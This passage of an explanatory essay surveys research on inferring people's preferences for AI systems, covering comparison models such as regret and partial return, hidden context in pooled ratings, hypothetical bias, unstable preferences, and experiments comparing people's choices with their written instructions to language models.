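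| Noisy comparisons of complete trips | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting point, and the rewards of events that no trip can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trips | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trips | Everything that noisy comparisons of complete trips leave open, plus the scale of the rewards, and perhaps more |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trips | The scale and the rewards of impossible events; in some environments, up to any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
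| Choices between gambles over complete trips | Everything that noisy comparisons of complete trips leave open, plus the scale |

Mistakes make answers more informative, as they do with behaviour, because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another. Answers without mistakes show only how the options rank. Suppose a traveller always prefers a punctual flight to the train and the train to a late flight. These answers fit rewards of 10 for the punctual flight, 7 for the train and 0 for the late flight, but they also fit rewards of 20, 7 and 0. If half of all flights are late, a flight is worth 5 on average in the first case and 10 in the second, so the traveller should take the train in the first case and fly in the second. The learner can settle this by asking whether the traveller prefers the train or a flight that's late half the time.

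The benefit of mistakes depends on people making them at exactly the rate the formula implies. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how much better an option is. The learner would also have to ask the same person the same question many times, and most people would remember their earlier answer. The fourth row is therefore best read as an upper limit on what comparisons could establish.

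Even so, this limit is much higher than the one for behaviour. A reward function inferred from behaviour can fail in a new environment, but one that gives the right reward to every possible event will still work there, unless the environment contains new events.

All of these results assume that the learner has the right response model. Saying "flight A" is an action, just as booking flight A is, so the theorem that any behaviour fits any values applies to answers too. Even sincere answers can violate the learner's assumptions, and researchers have documented several ways this happens.

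### What people compare when they compare two clips

When a person says that one clip is better than another, the usual assumption is that they added up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the *partial return*. They propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best course of action, which they call its *regret*. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

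$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that the person could still collect from that point on.

Suppose that each hour of travelling has a reward of −1, and that two clips both start five hours from home. In clip A, the traveller rides two hours towards home. In clip B, they board the wrong train and after two hours are seven hours from home. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a person who compared partial returns would pick each clip half of the time. The regret of clip A is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, and that of clip B is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. A person who compared regret would pick A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$, which seems much closer to what people would do. A learner based on partial return would have to fit the same answer by assigning extra reward to something pleasant in clip A,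 such as the scenery.

Partial return has another weakness, even when people do compare sums. Suppose each hour of travelling earns the traveller 1 instead of costing them 1. The sum for every two-hour clip then rises by 4, so the difference between any two of them stays the same, and so do people's answers. But a learner that assigns travelling a positive reward will book the longest trip it can find. The result in the fourth row of the table still holds, because it allows people to compare clips of different lengths, and even to compare a clip with nothing at all, whereas researchers usually show clips of equal length.

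To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught subjects a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The subjects then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Regret predicted these answers better than partial return did. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means regret typically gave a probability of about 57% to the person's answer, and partial return about 54%. Neither model was very good, partly because subjects could answer "same", which neither model can predict better than a coin toss.

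The better model also needed fewer answers. With between 18 and 90 of them, the learner that assumed regret found a nearly optimal policy more often than the one that assumed partial return. With 181 or more, both always found one. This comparison understates the disadvantage of assuming partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help that model. Without those answers, the learner that used it did worse than a van that moved at random.

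Regret makes its own questionable assumption that people can recognise the best course of action when they see it. It also implies that they judge decisions and ignore luck. But someone who watches a person buy a lottery ticket and win might well prefer that clip to one of the person keeping their money. Whether they are judging the decision or the outcome probably depends on who they are and on the wording of the question.

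Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to use this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They kept the learner's model and changed how people answered, in the same delivery game. They taught ten subjects to compute partial return and ten to compute regret. Each group's answers fitted the model it had been taught significantly better than untrained subjects' answers did. When the subjects moved to a new game, the training in partial return still had an effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.

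Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game that involved chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards a model the researchers hadn't been aiming for. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the estimates of these effects are imprecise.

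Answers that fit the model are not necessarily more useful, either. The subjects trained to compute partial return followed it closely, but the learner got a worse reward function from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attributed this to ambiguities in partial return itself.

The choice between these models currently matters little for most chatbots. The people who help train them usually compare single replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the models then largely stop differing. The choice should matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, because a person may be comparing two parts of an unfinished job.

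### Answers from different people, or from the same person in different moods

Developers usually pool the answers of many people, and the learner's data doesn't show who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but is missing from that data. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, partly by asking them whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of these customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

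Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Its average value is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so the chatbot should include it. But the answers don't record how much each student cared, and 80% of them go against including it. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives leaving it out a reward that is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher.

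With more than two options, the result can't even be called a majority decision. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of options comes up equally often, the standard method ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose 60% of travellers like a direct flight best, then the train, then the bus, and the other 40% like the train best, then the bus, then the flight. The train ranks first, winning an average of 70% of its comparisons to the flight's 60%, although most travellers prefer the flight.

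| Option | Wins against the flight | Wins against the train | Wins against the bus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Train | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bus | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner ranks the train first, although most people prefer the flight. If the designer had left out the bus, which is nobody's first choice, the flight would have ranked first. A designer can therefore change which option the learner ranks first by adding another that hardly anyone wants.

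This also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour the flight claim to prefer the bus to the train, the train's average falls to 40% and the flight wins. It is hard to say how often people do this deliberately, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they approved of.

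One person's choices can also depend on hidden context. A traveller who takes the fast flight for work and the cheap one for holidays will seem inconsistent if the learner's data omits the purpose of each trip. If the hidden factors add the same kind of random variation to every option, the inferred ranking still matches the average values. In general, though, no method can recover the average values from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons people give.

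*Distributional preference learning* is a way to detect the problem. Instead of one number per option, the learner estimates a range of values that the option might have, depending on what it can't see. It then calculates what share of the variation in value comes from the options themselves:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variation between options}}{\text{variation between options} + \text{average variation within an option}}$$

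A low $r^2$ suggests that something important is missing from the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In half of them, people had picked the more helpful of two chatbot replies, and in the other half, the more harmless one. For one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without labels. For another version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order. Both versions had a lower $r^2$ on the mixed data, but 0.53 was the mixed-data value in one and the harmlessness value in the other, so researchers can't use a fixed threshold to tell whether context is missing.

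A learner can also use the estimated ranges to be more cautious. The researchers tested learned reward functions on prompts that people had designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. Standard learning on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. A learner that scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated range did so for 13%, and was almost as accurate at recognising helpful replies to ordinary prompts (66% against 68%).

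This kind of caution would not help the students who need the Pell Grant. Including the information is worth −1 at worst and leaving it out is worth 0, so a cautious learner would leave it out too. Finding the missing context is better, and often the easiest way is to ask ("Are you looking for financial aid?").

### Answers that cost nothing

People can say they would pay $60 more for a direct flight without having to spend the money. Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when real money is involved *hypothetical bias*. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combines 29 experimental studies, in which people overstated the value they placed on goods by a factor of about three on average. They overstated it less for private goods than for public ones.

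A later meta-analysis of 28 studies that asked for hypothetical and real values in the same way found a median ratio of just 1.35. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few very large ratios, which the later data included, raise an average much more than a median. The meta-analysis also found less bias when people chose between options than when they answered in other formats, which is an argument for comparisons.

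A learner could correct for the bias by dividing the amounts people state by the typical ratio, which Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi call a calibration factor. But it is hard to know which ratio to use. The traveller's $60 becomes $44 with a factor of 1.35 but $20 with a factor of three. If the direct flight costs $40 more, the learner should book it only in the first case. In another review that Stefani and colleagues describe, the ratio ranged from 0.75, meaning people understated their values, to 26.

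People seem to exaggerate what they would pay for public goods more than for private ones, so their answers can put the two in the wrong order. Suppose a traveller says they would pay $20 for more legroom and $25 to offset the flight's emissions. If they overstate the legroom by a factor of 1.35 and the offset by a factor of three, the legroom is really worth about $15 to them and the offset about $8.

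Hypothetical bias can be less of a problem for an assistant than for a survey, because the assistant can act on the answers. "Shall I book the direct flight for $60 more?" is not hypothetical if the assistant then books it. The bias is more likely to distort the answers people give when they first set up an assistant and fill in a form about what they generally like.

### Preferences that don't exist before the question

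Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, the person has no preference until the learner asks. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people could choose option A over option B and yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. No reward function fits both answers, because A can't be worth both more and less than B. The order a learner inferred would depend on whether it asked only for comparisons or only for ratings.

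Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads. On some questions they may have no opinion and answer just to be cooperative. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. The correlations on some issues were so low that many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude.

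In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in two sets of ratings of the kind developers use to train chatbots. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

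These are extreme cases. When the researchers compared the same person's ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Those figures come from only three pairs of prompts, but they suggest that most people's answers are fairly stable and that a sizeable minority are not.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harmfulness scores about 13 points lower on average. In small samples, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency pushes the results in one direction instead of averaging out.

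Part of that pattern could come from the scale, though. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so people with high ratings would look more consistent even if their opinions were no firmer than anyone else's. Removing people who look inconsistent would then remove the more lenient raters rather than the less reliable ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering people this way improves the resulting reward functions.

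A simpler explanation for these inconsistencies is that bored raters click at random. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies also appear among raters who pass attention checks, which makes boredom less likely to be the full explanation. But a rater can pass an attention check and still not care about the question, such as how good "Hi there!" is as a greeting.

### Helping people to form a preference

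If people construct their preferences, an assistant could help them do it well. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, June 2026) proposed this, building on Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 argument that preferences form through interaction. Its example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which is the depth of the tread. Lug depth affects where it is safe to walk, but asking this person what depth they want is pointless until someone explains it.

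A scheme from economics divides product features into three types. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience* feature, they first need to see examples, and for a *credence* feature, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, they need an explanation. A feature's type can vary from person to person, depending on what they know.

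In one experiment, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. For each feature, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they had asked for an explanation.

The experiment shows that people often want help before they answer, but it is weaker evidence that the help gave them real preferences. The researchers counted any written reply as a preference, but a person with no opinion can still write one, especially after someone has gone to the trouble of showing them examples. Asking again a week later would have helped to show which replies reflected real preferences.

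Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item but starts out aware of only a few of their preferences, and becomes aware of others when the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing. After up to five turns, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one. None of the five language models tested led shoppers to the target more than 56% of the time in any of the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but its shoppers picked the target only 27.6% of the time when they had to discover their preferences during the conversation.

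The agents asked many questions but usually didn't explain technical features. They also described items incompletely, often repeating features the shopper already knew. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

These results show that the agents didn't do what the theory recommends, but they can't show that the theory is right, because the researchers programmed the simulated shoppers to follow it. The shoppers also had a fixed target, so they were discovering their preferences rather than constructing them. An agent that chooses which examples to show a real person could influence what that person comes to want.

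### Asking in ways that reveal weak answers

Designers can't avoid all of these problems, but they can ask questions in ways that reveal them. The easiest way is to let people say that they have no preference. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Knox and colleagues offered two such options, "same" and "can't tell". A "same" answer is evidence that two clips are about equally good, so it should bring their estimated rewards closer together. Knox and colleagues left out the "can't tell" answers because they don't provide that evidence.

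The learner can also ask the same thing twice, in different words or on different days. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a traveller doesn't care where they sit, and otherwise they are equally likely to prefer the window or the aisle. If they do care, they answer truthfully, and if they don't, they answer at random. A learner that assumed everyone had a preference would be certain after hearing "window" once. But people who don't care say "window" half of the time, so the probability that this traveller really prefers it is

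$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

If they say "window" again the following week, it rises to two thirds. If they say "aisle", the learner can conclude that they don't care. This assumes that a traveller with no preference doesn't remember the first answer and repeat it, so it helps to leave some time between the questions. For a large set of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small share of the items, which would at least show how common the problem is.

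A person can have a preference and still give answers that seem to conflict. People who say that winning the lottery is better than losing, but that buying a ticket is a bad decision, are answering two different questions, one about the outcome and one about the choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer, because together they contain more information than either alone. Consistent answers can also mislead. If a traveller always rates quiet flights as the most "comfortable" and the learner interprets the word as referring to legroom, repeating the question will never reveal the misunderstanding, but asking what the traveller means by "comfortable" might.

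Whatever the learner asks, it should stay as uncertain as the answers justify, because its uncertainty affects what it should do. Suppose a window seat is worth $40 to a traveller who prefers one and nothing to a traveller who doesn't care, and the airline charges $25 extra for it. After the traveller answers "window" once, the seat is worth $20 on average, so the learner should accept any seat that has no extra charge. After a second "window", the seat is worth about $27, so the learner should pay for it.

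## Do choices or self-descriptions predict people better?

A booking assistant could ask a traveller how they feel about tight connections, or look at the connections they have chosen before. To compare the two methods, researchers can give each kind of evidence to a separate copy of the same AI model and see which copy better predicts what the traveller chooses next.

In early 2026, Ellis and Huang compared choices and self-descriptions as ways to predict how people choose between lotteries. Each of their 267 subjects made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and they could look back at their choices as they wrote. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, received only the choices, and another received only the instructions. The subjects then made 13 new choices,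 without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the two copies. A bonus could depend on what either copy chose, so the subjects had a reason to choose honestly and write clearly.

| What Claude received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
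| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices predicted people better than instructions by only three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. Compared with knowing nothing about the person, choices added nine points and instructions added six.

Two choices were enough to predict people as well as the instructions did, as long as the choices came from the harder pairs. Almost everyone picks the same lottery when one is clearly better, so those choices reveal little about a particular person.

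Claude's own descriptions of the 13 choices predicted people about as well as the choices themselves, so this information can be put into words, but the subjects mostly didn't manage to do it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. We can't tell from this whether people lacked the patience, the vocabulary or the self-knowledge to write better ones.

Some preferences are also hard to describe. Many people would take $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of risk, people who prefer the $30 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second. For each reversal of this general kind in a subject's first 13 choices, accuracy fell by about 4.1 points for the copy with the instructions and 2.6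 points for the copy with the choices. The two copies did about equally well for subjects with no reversals.

### Do people know which works better for them?

The choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked each subject which copy should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most people picked the copy they expected to do better, but they were poor at predicting which one would.

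This result is a little unfair to the subjects. With only 13 test questions, one lucky prediction could make one copy "better" for a given person, and nobody could foresee that. The result still suggests that an assistant can't solve the problem by letting people choose how it learns about them.

The main results were similar when the researchers replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 wrote less useful descriptions of people's choices than Claude did. Its accuracy was 71% with its own descriptions and 74% with Claude's.

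The experiment's design favours choices in one respect, because the test was another set of choices of the same kind. The "revealed" preferences were themselves answers to 13 questions, so the experiment mainly compared many small questions with one open question. It doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them.

Still, the result fits other evidence that people do not reliably know their own reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. The participants then ranked four considerations by importance. On average they ranked urgency first, but urgency had no overall correlation with their choices, whereas the effort of writing the email correlated strongly with them. A rule that weighted the considerations by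 their stated importance predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted them equally and 61.3% for one with weights derived from people's choices.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which seems too strong. People ranked effort almost as high as urgency (2.18 against 2.06 on average, where 1 is the top rank). They also seemed to want help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unusual ones, although this pattern was not statistically significant. Urgency may therefore have made people want more help with some emails and less with others, so that the effects cancelled out on average.

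People's written preferences seem to predict their choices better when a system has very little other data about them. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) reports that language models given only people's descriptions of their tastes recommended items about as well as standard methods that used people's past preferences for particular items.

### General priorities and specific requests

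Many chatbots let people describe the answers they want, often in general terms such as "accurate" or "creative". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined whether such descriptions match the answers people rate highly. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of a chatbot's answers mattered to them. Each person then had about six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the person rated every answer out of 100. The analysis used 29,347 ratings.

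Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On average across the seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority rewarded the matching feature only 0.09 points more, which is indistinguishable from zero.

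The researchers then measured the models' qualities using other participants' opinions. People who gave factuality a high priority might give higher ratings to models that others considered factual. This time the average effect was 0.93 points. The effect fell to about zero when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. So people's priorities reflected something specific about their tastes, but counting numbers and capital letters was a poor way to measure those tastes. Part of the difference may also come from averaging many people's opinions, which removes noise that remains in a measure of a single text.

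An effect of 0.93 points is still small, given that the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The strongest text feature was length, which the survey never asked about. Answers one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points on average. People's general priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much they liked length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A specific instruction such as "keep it to a paragraph" is therefore probably more useful than a general one such as "be helpful".

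Neither people's stated priorities nor their other ratings did much to predict which answers they would prefer. A model of what people like in general ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities didn't detectably improve this, and neither did using their other ratings to learn personal weights for each text feature. The most useful personal information was the person's written feedback from other conversations, which added 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of general taste that used no personal information.

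A few choices helped much more with lotteries than with chatbot answers because lotteries differ in only a few ways, and the experimenters picked pairs that would separate one kind of person from another. Chatbot answers differ in many more ways, and people talked about whatever they liked. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between people, especially in how much they liked long answers. But six conversations were too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. Separate estimates from two halves of a person's conversations were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

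### When people act against their own aims

In the lottery experiment, the copy that best predicted someone's choices would presumably also have served them best. That isn't true when people act against their own aims, like the smoker who wants to quit.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host. If a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

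Their model divides a person into an impulsive part and a part that thinks ahead. Suppose someone opens an app to watch travel videos. After each video, there is a probability $q$ that they still want another. There is also a probability $p$ that the video tempts them into the next one whether they want it or not, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*. A video they want is worth $\bar v$ on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ if they spent it elsewhere. Then

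$$\text{videos watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value to the person} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each expression covers the videos the person wanted, and the second covers the ones they watched only because they couldn't stop. The part of the person that thinks ahead knows roughly what a visit will be worth, so they don't open the app if that value is negative.

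With $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the averages look like this:

| Moreishness $p$ | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0, because they stay away | 0 |
| 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

In the fourth and sixth rows, people watch 19 videos on average, but the visit is worth 1 in one row and 19 in the other. A platform that measures only how long people stay can't tell these two cases apart. If it keeps making its videos more moreish, viewing rises steadily until people suddenly quit. In this example, viewing peaks at 20 videos, when $p$ is about 0.91 and the visit is worth nothing to the viewer.

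The platform in this model has no advertisers and aims only to make its users happy. It harms them because it assumes that what they do is what they want. Asking people how many videos they had meant to watch could reveal the mistake, because the two groups would answer 10 and 19. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend simply minimising unwanted viewing, though, because people who never open the app have none, and a more tempting video can also be a better one.

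### Engagement and what people say they want

Evidence from real platforms suggests that the gap exists but varies with the content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter, which ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

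Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. In the survey, though, users valued the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations more than the most recent ones, and they valued the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations less. The ranking also selected angrier tweets and more tweets that were hostile to the reader's political opponents.

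The researchers then simulated a feed for each user from the ten tweets that user said they most wanted. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a larger pool might produce better feeds.

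Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, recommended articles based on what people would ideally want to read. They first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read various news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both preferences from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people each reacted to 42 articles and received one recommendation, which was either the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

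For 2,504 of these people, the actual and ideal recommendations were different articles. For instance, the models for actual preferences were more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal, and the models for ideal preferences were more likely to recommend tips on personal finance.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
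| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People in the ideal group also said they would pay about 19% more for the service, although nobody had to pay. These benefits are evidence for following people's ideals, but the measures are biased towards ideals, because someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably also say that reading about it made them better off. The experiment covered only one article per person, so it can't show whether people would keep using such a service or return to one that recommended the scandal.

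### Which source should win when they conflict?

Suppose someone tells their assistant they want to read more foreign news, then opens celebrity stories every evening. One argument for following their behaviour is that statements can be aspirational. Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that a person *desires to hold*, and people may like the idea of being someone who reads foreign news more than they like reading it. In that case, an assistant that filled their evenings with foreign news would serve their self-image but make their evenings less enjoyable. Statements can also be unreliable because people give up nothing by making them, as research on hypothetical bias shows. Finally, replacing what someone chooses with something more improving is paternalistic, even if the ideal is their own.

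On the other hand, someone who says they want to quit smoking already knows that they smoke. They have considered the behaviour and rejected it, whereas smoking a cigarette out of habit involves little, if any, thought about whether to quit. This is a good reason to give people's statements more weight when they have noticed the conflict with their behaviour, but a weaker one when they haven't, as with the people who thought urgency decided which emails they wanted help with.

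Kleinberg and colleagues side with the part of a person that thinks ahead, but they assume that its preferences are the person's actual ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't get this kind of normative assumption from behaviour. Considered answers can also contain the biases that people blame on impulse. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their political opponents. They contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences made people see less from their own racial or religious group. People may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse.

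More experiments of this kind won't settle the dispute, because the measure of success each one uses tends to favour one side. Ellis and Huang tested their predictions against later choices, and past choices predicted better than self-descriptions. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, actual preferences did better on clicks, while ideal preferences did better on how people judged the result. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what people truly prefer when impatience or a wish to look good makes them say one thing and do another.

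An AI model that receives both a person's choices and their instructions has to decide which to follow when the two conflict. In the lottery experiment, the copy of Claude given the choices and the copy given the instructions disagreed on 25% of the new questions. One of them had to be right each time, and their overall scores imply that the copy given the choices was right in about 56% of these cases. But when Claude received both, it followed the instructions in 67% of the conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude favoured the instructions more because Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on users' stated goals, but the two models differ in many other ways.

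Following the instructions made Claude somewhat less accurate here if it gave extra weight to people's statements indiscriminately, and there is little reason to do that with lotteries. Most people would presumably be happy for an assistant to learn from their choices if they had merely described them badly. The case for following what people say is much stronger when they regret their behaviour.

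Choices and self-descriptions can also conflict because people change. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current methods mostly treat personalisation as a static task, although someone exploring a new hobby may have short-lived preferences. Someone who asked for foreign news before an election and stopped reading it afterwards may have lost interest.

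To tell an aim from an aspiration, an assistant could look at what people do when temptation is further away. A diner who takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop is acting on their stated aim. Similarly, paying for a newspaper subscription and setting a time limit on a gossip app is evidence that someone means it when they say they want more foreign news. If they have never done anything like this, the assistant should take the statement less literally, though it needn't ignore it. Even when the assistant acts on a stated aim, it needn't remove every temptation. Someone who says they want more foreign news may be happiest with one foreign story before the celebrity ones.

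## What does being asked cost the person?

Answering a question about preferences takes time and mental effort, and may interrupt something else. Being asked can also make people reveal things they would rather keep private. Less obviously, people who have just answered a question seem to check the result less carefully. Learning from behaviour avoids most of these problems, but people then have to put up with being watched, and they have to find and undo wrong guesses.

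### Thousands of quick answers

A single answer can take very little time. When Christiano and colleagues trained game players and simulated robots in 2017, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips. Each task needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons, which took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours in total. The simulated robots needed 700 comparisons per task, or about 47 minutes at four seconds each. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives 5,500 comparisons as the minimum for this method, but the robot tasks needed far fewer, so this can't be a general minimum.

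These numbers were low for the time. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the learner did. If people had supplied every reward, they would have had to watch for hundreds or thousands of hours.

The number of questions is also a poor guide to how much time they take. In earlier experiments by Akrour and colleagues, people compared whole runs. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

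Developers of language models need far more answers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service that collects people's prompts to chatbots and their votes on the replies. By 7 February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. If each vote took 30 seconds, voting alone would have taken about 2,080 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

The effort of answering questions is easy to bear when many people share it. A traveller's personal assistant can't divide its questions among many people, because only the traveller can say what they want.

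### Comparisons, forms and free descriptions

Answering is also much harder for some people than for others. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how fast an assistive robot should move while helping to prepare a meal, how often it should tell them what it was doing, and how much distance it should keep. The participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways, in varying order.

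| Method | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings on a questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Describing their reactions in their own words | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Comparing every pair of options | 30 min, the limit | No, about 41 of 153 comparisons |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard set of scales that includes mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. On average, they rated free description as less of a burden than comparisons on every scale. They also found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though it took two minutes longer. They rated effort and frustration slightly higher for free description than for the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had come straight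 from the comparisons. With only ten people, the differences between the two quicker methods are quite uncertain.

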